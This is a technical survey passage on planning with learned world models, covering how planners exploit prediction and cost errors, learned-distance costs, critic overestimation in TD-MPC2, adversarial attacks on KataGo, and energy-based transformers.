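In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". One of their examples is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network on recordings of a conventional controller, then used gradients to find valve settings that would raise the output from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The resulting plan switched the valves abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

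In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the model was accurate after a few episodes, and neither CEM nor the gradient-based planner exploited it. In Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with more joints to control, both planners predicted more reward than they obtained, and the gap was much wider with gradients. When the agent replanned after every action, CEM still reached an average return of about 11,000, but the gradient-based planner failed because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Boney and colleagues argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model, which would explain why few people used gradients for planning despite their efficiency.

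Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found the same difference between planners in a latent world model, DINO-WM. LeCun is a co-author. They measure exploitation with the *model-simulator gap*. Let $o_H$ be the image that the simulator shows after executing the plan, with $\hat z_H$ and $z_g$ as in the planning formula. Then

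$$\Delta = \underbrace{\|\mathrm{enc}(o_H) - z_g\|_2^2}_{\text{true cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\|\hat z_H - z_g\|_2^2}_{\text{predicted cost}}$$

A large positive gap means that the plan ends much farther from the goal than the model predicts. Both terms are distances in latent space, so the gap captures errors in the predicted dynamics but does not show whether latent distance is a good measure of progress.

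They measured the gap between predicted and true cost on 50 unseen trajectories from PointMaze, a task in which a ball must roll through a maze to a goal 25 steps away. As the gradient-based planner ran, the predicted cost fell but the true cost did not, so the gap grew. With CEM, both costs fell and the gap stayed near zero. CEM also had higher success rates with replanning, solving 92% of PointMaze problems to the gradient-based planner's 68%, and 66% to 42% on Reacher, a two-joint arm. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door to another room, the two planners were almost level, with CEM at 82% and the gradient-based planner at 80%.

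Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness of gradients. Following the gradient may carry the action sequence smoothly out of the training distribution, where prediction errors are large. Alternatively, the cost may be bumpy as a function of the actions, with many poor local minima, because training rewards accurate predictions but not well-behaved derivatives. To test whether missing data was the cause, they ran the planner's action sequences in the simulator and retrained the model on the results. Success on PointMaze rose to 88%, but the gap did not shrink, which suggests that the shape of the cost function matters too.

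A third reason is the number of action variables. A PointMaze plan has 25 actions of two numbers each, so it has 50 dimensions. For a small step of a given length, moving along the gradient changes the predicted cost the most, and moving in a random direction changes it on average only $\sqrt{2/(50\pi)} \approx 11\%$ as much. A gradient planner can easily reach an error that shows up only when all 50 numbers shift in a coordinated way, but sampling has trouble finding it. CEM refits its distribution many times, though, so it may reach some of the same errors later.

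### When more gradient steps stop helping

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, followed a gradient search step by step on a harder task, AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Their planner, H-JEPA, has three levels. The upper two choose subgoals, and the lowest chooses the robot's movements. Each level takes up to 90 gradient steps. From each of 720 saved states, they executed the movements planned after different numbers of gradient steps, resetting the simulator to the same state each time.

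The distance to the current subgoal after execution fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Over the 90 steps, the gap between the executed and predicted distances rose from 8.6 to 16.7. The predicted distance therefore fell by about 10 while the executed distance fell by 1.9, so roughly four-fifths of the predicted improvement did not occur in execution.

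They also tested how well the same network ranks plans from different sources. At each of 300 states, they executed eight plans from gradient search and eight recorded action sequences that started from similar states. For the recorded sequences, the network's ranking correlated at 0.41 with the true order, and it picked the best of the eight 27% of the time. For the plans from gradient search, the correlation was -0.03, and it picked the best 12% of the time, about as often as chance (12.5%).

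The search was still useful. The plan that the model picked from the search outputs ended at an average distance of 24.3, against 30.1 for the recorded sequences, which were unrelated to the current goal. Part of the fall in correlation probably occurred only because the search outputs all have low predicted costs and may differ less in quality than recorded actions do. However, the model's overestimates averaged 17.4 on the search outputs and 1.9 on the recordings, and a narrower range of quality can't explain that difference.

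Liu and colleagues decoded the top-level subgoals into positions in the maze. In failed runs, 2.3% of these subgoals were inside a wall and 14.3% were within 0.8 metres of one, compared with 0.9% and 7.1% in successful runs.

### Executing the plan after every round of search

The near-zero gap for CEM on PointMaze suggested that sampling planners are safe from this problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this more widely in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They ran the standard search on world models released by other groups and executed the plan from every round in the simulator, beginning each time from the starting state. They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicted success but the plan fails in the simulator, and *genuine* if it works in the simulator.

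The test of DINO-WM on Wall used 148 problems and the same 30-round CEM settings as the test of LeWorldModel on Push-T. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search ran for 60. The median predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after round 11. With LeWorldModel, success fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door. On all three tasks, the full search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

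The *adversarial rate* turns this into one number. Among the problems that the plan of at least one round solves, it is the fraction that the final plan fails:

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Of these, failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
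| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
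| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The rate is between 14% and 68% for seven of the thirteen combinations, which include both planners and all three world models, and at most 8% for the other six. On Wall with CEM and DINO-WM, the search passed through a working plan on 122 of 148 problems (82%) but returned one on only 58.

CEM exploited DINO-WM in none of the 50 PointMaze problems, though with so few problems the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The result agrees with what Agrawal and colleagues found on the same task with the same world model. It does not carry over to Wall.

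Unlike the failure rate, the adversarial rate leaves out problems that no round solved, though the final plan may exploit the model there too. On Cube with CEM, the final plan failed 73 of 200 problems, and only 25 of those had been solved in an earlier round. The adversarial rate may also include some bad luck. Each problem gets 30 chances to count as solved, so a plan near the success threshold can succeed in round 14 and fail in round 30 without exploiting anything. This could account for some of the rates below 10%, but it can't explain the result on Wall, where success falls steadily for dozens of rounds.

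Tian and colleagues could compare the earlier successful plan with the final failing one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time. This is largely expected, since a longer search nearly always lowers the predicted cost. Stronger evidence comes from executing 50 candidates from a single round and comparing the differences in predicted cost with the differences in true cost. On Wall, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% at round 20. From then on, the ranking reflected model error more than real quality.

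At 44%, a candidate with a lower predicted cost still has a somewhat lower true cost on average. This is compatible with a true cost that was already rising, because CEM keeps only the few candidates with the very lowest predicted costs, and an average over all candidates is a poor guide to those few. CEM's final averaging can also do harm, because the mean of a path that passes left of an obstacle and one that passes right may run into the obstacle.

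Tripling the number of candidates per round gave no significant gain. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall but fell from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.76 on TwoRoom. Stopping the search at a round chosen on separate problems gave 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube, which recovers the peak success rate but not the problems that the search solved only in other rounds.

These measurements come from a single preprint, and every task is small and simulated: a dot crossing a room, a two-joint arm, a block or a cube to move. The highest rate, 68%, comes from an MPPI planner that Tian and colleagues ported to DINO-WM themselves. The agent also executes each plan to the end, whereas a deployed agent would replan and could recover from some bad plans. However, the world models are public and the test needs no training, so other groups can repeat it with little compute.

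### Can the model's own predictions reveal a bad plan?

If adversarial plans looked unusual to the model, the agent could reject them before acting. On problems that CEM had solved in some round, Tian and colleagues tested whether a score could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that failed. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

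| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of planned actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

No score gets above 0.63, and the predicted cost is almost useless. Selection explains much of this, because the planner has already pushed down the predicted cost of every plan it returns, leaving working and failing plans with similar values. Selection weakens the novelty scores in a similar way. The goal is a real image, so a predicted end state near the goal also resembles real data. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real frames are, as did 95% of those on Cube.

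The two action-based scores do a little better on Wall, where the bad plans often include oversized actions. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions leave the training range. The bad plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, so clipping every action to the training range leaves the adversarial rate at 16%.

A score might do better if it used information beyond how the planned trajectory looks. One such approach, covered in a later section, infers the actions from the predicted states and compares them with the planned ones.

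### The cause on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the high rate on Wall to an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels show it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, so it predicts that the agent's position changes half as much as it really does. If the goal is 10 units away, the predicted position reaches it after 10 units of action, which would really move the agent 20. The adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

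The image part of the prediction, by contrast, requires only 5 units. No plan can satisfy both parts as long as the model predicts as it learned to from the data, so a long search probably moves toward unusual action sequences for which the network's predictions happen to satisfy both.

An experiment supports this diagnosis. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the same model had an adversarial rate of 5%, whereas fine-tuning on the original labels left success about the same.

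This makes it harder to generalize from the largest rates. Four of the seven combinations with high rates are on Wall, including the 68% and the 52%, and a bookkeeping error explains much of at least the 52%. The other three are 47% on Reacher and 16% and 17% on Cube. So exploitation does not require mislabelled data, but the evidence for exploitation without such data comes from one world model on two tasks.

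The Wall model's validation loss was normal, so the usual quality check did not reveal the problem. TwoRoom is a clearer example. The released LeWorldModel checkpoint there had poor settings in its normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. Re-estimating them cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, while the adversarial rate for CEM rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. The model's average error fell about fivefold, but it did not become harder to exploit.

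### Did the search miss a good plan or overrate a bad one?

A planner can also fail because the search never tries a good plan, in which case the model may be blameless. *Search or Scoring?* separates the two causes using problems with a known solution $\bar a$, usually the recorded expert actions that produced the goal image. Let $C$ be the set of candidates that CEM evaluated. If

$$\hat J(\bar a) < \min_{a \in C} \hat J(a)$$

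the model gives the known solution a lower predicted cost than everything CEM tried, and more or better search could have helped. The paper calls this a *search failure*. Otherwise, the model rates some candidate at least as highly as a plan that works, which is a *scoring failure*.

Most failures on Push-T were search failures (29 of 34 with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM). In a development set, an oracle that executed 900 recorded candidates and picked a successful one if there was one would have fixed only 3 of 20 failures. This fits the low adversarial rates that Tian and colleagues measured on Push-T.

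Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, gave the opposite result. CEM with DINO-WM failed 67 of 112 problems, and all 67 were scoring failures. The typical predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solution and 0.32 for CEM's choice. Among CEM's lowest-cost candidates that failed when executed, the true cost was a median of 2.3 times the predicted cost. Latent distance separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed on the images that the simulator actually reached, but 0.54 when computed on the model's predictions of those images. The errors were therefore in the predicted dynamics, which is the kind of error that the model-simulator gap measures.

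On Metaworld, a bigger search did not reliably help, but it also did not cause a steep decline like the one on Wall. With DINO-WM, a CEM search with four times as many candidates lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 problems. Across problems, the reductions in predicted cost were almost uncorrelated with the changes in true cost (rank correlation -0.10), and full successes went from 45 to 43. On Push-T, the correlation was 0.51, and successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96. With JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a gain that chance could explain.

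A further experiment lowered the numerical precision of the world model's predictor, which makes its predictions cruder, and kept the Push-T problems and the planner the same. With DINO-WM, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM was less sensitive to the change, with no scoring failures at 6 bits and 73% at 4. Placing the goal twice as far away also turned half of DINO-WM's failures on Push-T into scoring failures, as one would expect if errors accumulate over the horizon.

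*Search or Scoring?* classifies 19 of 25 failures on Wall as search failures. This result and the 52% adversarial rate for the same task and world model can both be right, because the two tests compare the final plan with different alternatives. Suppose an early plan works and has a predicted cost of 0.3, the final plan fails and has a predicted cost of 0.1, and a scripted path through the door would have a predicted cost of 0.05. Tian and colleagues would count this as an adversarial plan, because the search gave up a working plan for a failing one with a lower predicted cost. *Search or Scoring?* would count it as a search failure, because the scripted path has the lowest predicted cost and CEM didn't find it. The problem sets also differ, and CEM solved 61% of one and 39% of the other.

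The same paper also reports only scoring failures in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with two world models trained on recordings of real robots. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to real hardware, but it is weak evidence because many of the problems hardly require movement. An agent that stands still solves 69 of 90, while CEM solved 75 with one model and 80 with the other.

### How far does the comparison with adversarial images go?

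An *adversarial example* is an input that someone optimizes until a neural network gives a confident wrong answer. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Planning has the same structure, since a search adjusts the input to a fixed network until it gives the desired output. The action sequence corresponds to the image, the goal to the class "cat", and the predicted cost to the classifier's score.

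The usual attack on a classifier $f$ starts from a real image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's error $\ell$ as large as possible. Planning has no such starting point:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_{a}\, \hat J(a)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change too small to alter what the image shows, so if the classifier's answer changes, the new answer must be wrong. A planner has no such limit, and a plan with a very low predicted cost may be exactly what the user wanted. On Push-T and PointMaze with DINO-WM, the final plan of a full CEM search never failed on a problem that an earlier plan had solved. Whether the search finds a good plan or a flaw in the model depends on the world model and the task.

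The number of variables probably explains part of the difference. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, while a plan on Wall or PointMaze has 50, so a search has much less room to find a flaw. Boney and colleagues saw the same pattern within planning, with exploitation in Half-cheetah and none in Cartpole. The number of variables can't be the whole explanation, because Wall and PointMaze plans are the same size, yet their adversarial rates with DINO-WM and CEM are 52% and 0%. More complex robots have many more joints, so exploitation may well increase when planners control them.

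Adversarial images also need an attacker. An unaltered photograph is very unlikely to contain the precise pattern that fools a classifier, and the classifier's operator can limit who submits images. A planner constructs its own inputs at every decision and selects them for low predicted cost, so it can run into these failures in ordinary use, and restricting outside access does not prevent them.

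Finally, anyone can observe a plan's outcome. A simulator shows directly whether the agent reached the goal, which made all the measurements in this section possible, whereas deciding that a mosaic is not a cat takes human judgement. On a physical robot, checking a plan means carrying it out, so the check reveals a bad plan only after the robot has acted.

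## What goes wrong when the cost or critic is itself learned?

A planner can fail even when its world model makes no mistakes. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows this by replacing the learned predictor with the real simulator. On sixteen Metaworld tasks, the planner looked five steps ahead and scored each candidate by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from a target state. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so perfect prediction gained almost nothing there. The score caused the failures, because a hand may first have to move in a way that increases the distance in order to grasp an object, and a five-step rollout ends before that move brings the distance down.

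A learned cost can mislead a planner in two ways. A *poor cost* ranks ordinary plans wrongly, even without a hard search. An *exploitable cost* ranks ordinary plans well enough but goes wrong on the plans that a hard search selects, as Goodhart's law describes. Searching less may help with an exploitable cost but not with a poor one. An experimenter can tell them apart by measuring how well the cost ranks unoptimized plans, then how well it ranks plans selected by a search.

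### Why a small latent distance may not mean that the goal is close

LeWorldModel plans by latent distance to the goal image, but the user usually wants to minimize something closer to $D^*(s,g)$, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from state $s$ to goal $g$. Neither training an encoder for next-state prediction nor using a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, which learns features of how images look, ensures that latent distance tracks $D^*$. Pictures of a dot just left and just right of a wall are almost identical, although the dot may have to cross half the room to reach the door.

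*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) also points out that Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, while $D^*(s,g)$ and $D^*(g,s)$ can differ a lot. For example, pushing a block into a corner takes a few steps, but getting it out again may take many.

These faults do little harm when the rollout is long enough to reach the goal, because the distance then only has to be smallest at the goal. It is, unless the encoder gives some other state nearly the same vector. When the goal lies beyond the horizon, the planner has to use the distance to rank states that are all some way from the goal. With a learned model and distant goals, Alrasheed and colleagues raised success from 23% to 47% by extending the rollout to the goal, and to 76% by planning toward nearby subgoals from an expert demonstration.

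Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, used a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom to measure how badly ranking by latent distance can go wrong. Singh encoded images of 7,140 pairs of positions and compared the latent distance in each pair with the true distance. The test involved no prediction or search.

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
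| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance reaches three-quarters of its maximum within the first 20 units. Past 80 units it is nearly flat, and past about 120 it declines slightly, so an agent far from its goal can lower its cost by moving away. When the goal was 100 steps away, the planner reached it in 13 of 50 runs. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

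The failure came from the distance calculation, which did not use the position information in the latent state. A linear function could recover the dot's position from that state to within about 2 units. The predictor did not cause the failure. Even 75 steps ahead, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead.

The same fault appears with a different encoder. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, built a world model on I-JEPA, a pretrained image encoder, and rendered a ball at every permitted position in a two-room environment called DotWall. Among pairs of positions across the wall from the goal, the position with the shorter route had the lower latent cost only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Near the doorway, 39%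 of the steps that shortened the route raised the cost.

All of these measurements use real images rather than plans that a search selected, so they can show that a cost is poor but not that a search exploited its errors.

### Replacing the distance

If the cost is the problem, replacing it should help even if the encoder, predictor and planner stay the same, and several groups have tried this.

Singh tested two replacements for the original latent distance. One is the distance between positions that a linear function reads out of the latent states. The other is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two states, trained on the number of frames between images in the same recording. The position-based cost tracks true distance better (correlation 0.99 against 0.82) but produces worse plans because it does not account for the wall. For two points a given distance apart, having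 the wall between them raises the step-counting network's cost by 24% but lowers the original latent distance by 4%.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos fitted a small adapter to the I-JEPA vectors. They began with starting positions close to the goal, where the raw distance works, and trained the adapter to give images late in a successful run a lower cost than early ones. They then moved the starting positions outward and repeated the process. Training did not use the true route lengths, but it required a success signal and, for DotWall, 6,121 practice runs.

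Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, trace part of the fault to the training term that prevents collapse. This term pushes all 192 latent dimensions toward equal variance, so dimensions with nothing to encode fill up with noise, and Euclidean distance counts them as much as the rest. Jang and Ryoo model the latent state as changing linearly from one step to the next, $z' = Az + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise. If both $z$ and $z'$ have the identity matrix $I$ as their covariance, the noise must supply whatever variance $A$ removes:

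$$I = AA^\top + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(\eta) = I - AA^\top$$

Fitting $A$ to recordings shows which directions are noisy. The method keeps the $k$ least noisy directions and computes the distance to the goal using only those. Keeping random directions instead gave no comparable gain. The method also made no difference for a world model trained without the term (52% before and after), as the explanation predicts.

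| Source | New cost | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Decoded position | TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 26% | 88% |
| Singh | Learned step count | TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 26% | 98% |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | Fitted adapter | DotWall | 54% | 98% |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | Fitted adapter | PointMaze | 82% | 96% |
| Jang and Ryoo | Least noisy directions | TwoRoom, doubled horizon | 60% | 97% |
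| Jang and Ryoo | Least noisy directions | PointMaze (U-shaped), doubled horizon | 42% | 97% |

The large gains all come from moving a dot or a ball around walls in two dimensions, where closeness and reachability differ most visibly. Jang and Ryoo found no clear gain on Push-T, Cube or Reacher. Their method changes only the cost, so it can't help when the latent state lacks the necessary information or the predictor is inaccurate.

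A learned cost can order recorded states very well and still be the wrong one to search with. Bai and Xiong also trained a step-counting cost, one that can differ by direction. On Push-T it ordered pairs of recorded states almost perfectly by the number of steps between them (rank correlation 0.95, against 0.65 for latent distance). But for tasks that involve touching and moving objects, they recommend planning with ordinary latent distance in an encoder trained alongside the step-counting cost. On Cube this improved success by 14.2 points over LeWorldModel.

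Singh's results on the weights that Maes and colleagues released show how a learned replacement for the cost can introduce new errors. The planner reached 14% of the distant goals with the original cost, 70% with the position-based cost, and only 34% with the step-counting network. Singh attributes the network's weak result to its training on real images, since the planner scores imagined states. On these weights, the network's error was 74% larger on imagined states than on real ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the 34% was measured after Singh had retrained the network on imagined states as well, which cut the excess error to 11%. The retraining used states imagined under recorded actions, but a CEM search tries many other action sequences and may find ones for which the network's estimate is far too low. Among the results on latent distance, this is the best candidate for exploitation.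 Measuring the network's error separately on CEM's chosen plans and on recorded ones would settle whether the search is exploiting it.

### Does the ranking get worse as the search narrows?

In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how well LeWorldModel's latent costs ranked candidates at three stages of a search on Push-T. They executed the candidates in the simulator to get their real costs. The rank correlation between latent and real costs was 0.40 for the random candidates of the first round, 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the final 30 elites.

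This looks like exploitation, but the correlation can fall for a harmless reason. Suppose that the latent distance between two real states is always between $\mu$ and $L$ times their true distance, and that the error of the predicted final state is at most $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues show that the latent cost of a plan then satisfies

$$\mu\, c_{\text{real}} - \epsilon \;\le\; c_{\text{latent}} \;\le\; L\, c_{\text{real}} + \epsilon$$

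Plan $i$ is therefore certain to rank ahead of plan $j$ only if $\mu\, c_{\text{real}}^{(j)} > L\, c_{\text{real}}^{(i)} + 2\epsilon$. With $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a plan with a real cost of 1 is certain to rank ahead only of plans with a real cost above 2.2. Candidates differ by this much early in the search, but the elites near the end have similar real costs, so small errors can change their order.

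Another result from the same work supports the harmless reading. Wang and colleagues trained a variant of LeWorldModel that also had to predict actions from latent states, and tested it with the same planner. After one pass through the training data, the variant solved 92.7% of Push-T problems against 49.3% for the original, yet its correlation among the elites was -0.01. An agent can therefore plan well with a cost that doesn't rank the elites reliably, presumably because most of the elites are good by then. Detecting exploitation requires checking whether the real cost of the elites rises during the search, as it did on Wall in the experiments of Tian and colleagues. The correlations come from only 15 pairs of start and goal, with one training run per model.

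In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared each plan's predicted cost with its realized cost, the latent distance to the goal after execution. As with the model-simulator gap, any disagreement comes from the predicted dynamics. On a version of Push-T with 24 visual styles, the rank correlation between the two costs was 0.15 to 0.17. Only 15% to 17% of the plans in the best tenth by predicted cost were also in the best tenth by realized cost, compared with 10% expected by chance.

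Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in training for prediction. If an encoder gives two different outcomes the same vector, the next state becomes easier to predict, but the planner can no longer tell apart the actions that led to them. They added a training term that requires a network to recover the action from two successive latent states, which is impossible when the encoder has merged the outcomes. The correlation rose to about 0.40, the overlap in the best tenth rose to 26–28%, and planning success rose from 9.1% to 77.2%. With a single visual style, planning success rose only from 72.2% to 87.5%.

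*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea as a diagnostic, freezing a world model and training a separate network to recover actions from pairs of latent states. On TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube, the network's performance on real transitions tracked planning success substantially better than prediction loss did. Measures based on this network ranked pairs of models correctly 98.8% of the time when their success rates differed by more than 5%. Some models made actions easy to recover from their own predictions, but the rule for recovering them failed on real transitions. Planning with such a model would rely on differences between plans that do not match real differences. These faults are in the representation and the dynamics, so fixing the cost alone would not remove them.

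### How a critic comes to overestimate

Latent distance is fixed once training ends. A critic is different, because in many agents it learns partly from its own estimates. TD-MPC2, an agent that Hansen, Su and Wang described in 2024, is a prominent example. It learns a latent world model, a reward predictor, a policy network $\pi$ and a critic $\hat Q$, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. TD-MPC2 works with rewards rather than costs, so higher is better. An MPPI planner searches for the action sequence with the highest

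$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r_t \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat Q\big(\hat z_H, \pi(\hat z_H)\big)$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The critic trains toward a target that combines one real reward with its own estimate for the next state, a method called *bootstrapping*:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat Q\big(z', \pi(z')\big)$$

The policy network learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so $\hat Q(z', \pi(z'))$ is close to the highest estimate available in that state and tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. If ten actions are equally good and the errors have standard deviation 1, the average excess is 1.54. The critic learns this excess through the target for the previous state, and the next maximum adds more. If nothing corrects the errors, the bias $b$ settles where $b = \gamma(b + 1.54)$, so it is about 14 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 150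 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Experience normally limits this growth, because when an agent tries an overrated action, the disappointing result enters the training data. But in TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions while the policy network supplies the action in the target. If the two disagree, the data may contain few of the actions the policy network chooses, and their estimates stay too high. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2. The bias is worse on tasks with more action variables, such as making a simulated humanoid robot with hands run, and TD-MPC2 also learns poorly on many of these tasks. The paper proposes keeping the policy network close to the behaviour policy (the planner whose actions fill the data), so that the targets use actions whose results the agent has seen. The problem depends on bootstrapping, which LeCun's simplest scheme for a critic avoids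 by using a stored intrinsic cost as the training target instead of the critic's own estimate.

A short lookahead barely reduces the effect of a critic's errors. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the critic's estimate keeps $0.99^3 \approx 97\%$ of its weight. But overestimation does not change the planner's choice if the critic overrates every action by the same amount. *TD-M(PC)²* proves a bound on the planner's loss in terms of the critic's error when the other errors are small, and uses it to explain why TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite a large bias.

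A learned critic can also underestimate the value of good actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested how TD-MPC2's critic valued the actions of a stronger policy, taken from the related agent BMPC, on Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog has to run. A critic trained without the planner gave values that were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. One trained with the MPPI planner also gave values that were too low, but by much less, probably because the planner's random samples had explored more good actions. This is compatible with overestimation, since a critic tends to overrate the actions its own policy selects for high estimates and may underrate good actions it has never seen.

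The targets are inflated by selecting on noisy estimates, which is a Goodhart effect. Whether the planner also exploits the critic at run time is a separate question. One could test this by freezing all the networks, increasing the number of samples the planner uses, and comparing the predicted total reward with the reward the agent collects. If the critic is merely poor, the agent will do badly at every search size, whereas if the planner exploits it, the collected reward will rise at first and then fall as the search grows.

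### Does tree search protect a learned value network?

Board games let researchers study a learned value without errors in the dynamics, because the program is given the exact rules. KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays better than any human, combines a value network and a policy network with tree search. It measures search effort in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

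*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's networks fail to detect the danger until it is too late. The attack can succeed even when KataGo searches with ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play it without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the attack does not rely on the tiny numerical changes behind most adversarial images.

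Search helps only if it reaches positions that the networks evaluate correctly. A Go position often has around 250 legal moves, so ten million visits could not cover every line even three moves deep ($250^3 \approx 15.6$ million). The program therefore relies on its networks to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate the positions where they end. If the capture lies deeper than the search goes, the networks make the same error at the end of nearly every line.

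KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by continuing to train the attackers. An updated attacker won 65% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attacker and from another with a different strategy. Another attacker, which aims for a larger, oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The attackers did better against the undefended program, so this training made the attack harder without eliminating it. We can't tell how much search helps by comparing the two percentages, since both players differ between them.

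KataGo beats the best humans in ordinary play, so its value network is generally good. It fails where an opponent has optimized against it, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A planner on its own has no such opponent, so these games are not evidence that it would steer itself into comparable positions. They do show that a learned value function's errors can persist even with a perfect model and a very large search. One could separate the opponent's contribution from ordinary weakness by starting KataGo from ring positions and letting it play both sides. If it still misjudges them, the attack only leads it to errors that were already present.

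### Energy-Based Transformers: descending a learned verifier

The same difficulty arises in models that search for an answer rather than an action. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) introduces networks that return an energy for a context $x$ and a candidate answer $\hat y$. The paper calls the energy function a verifier. To answer, the model starts from a random candidate and improves it by gradient descent:

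$$\hat y_{j+1} = \hat y_j - \alpha\, \nabla_{\hat y} E_\theta(x, \hat y_j)$$

This is gradient-based planning, except that it optimizes an answer instead of an action sequence. According to *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026), the number of steps can be fixed in advance or depend on a stopping condition. The procedure can also refine several candidates and return the one with the lowest energy.

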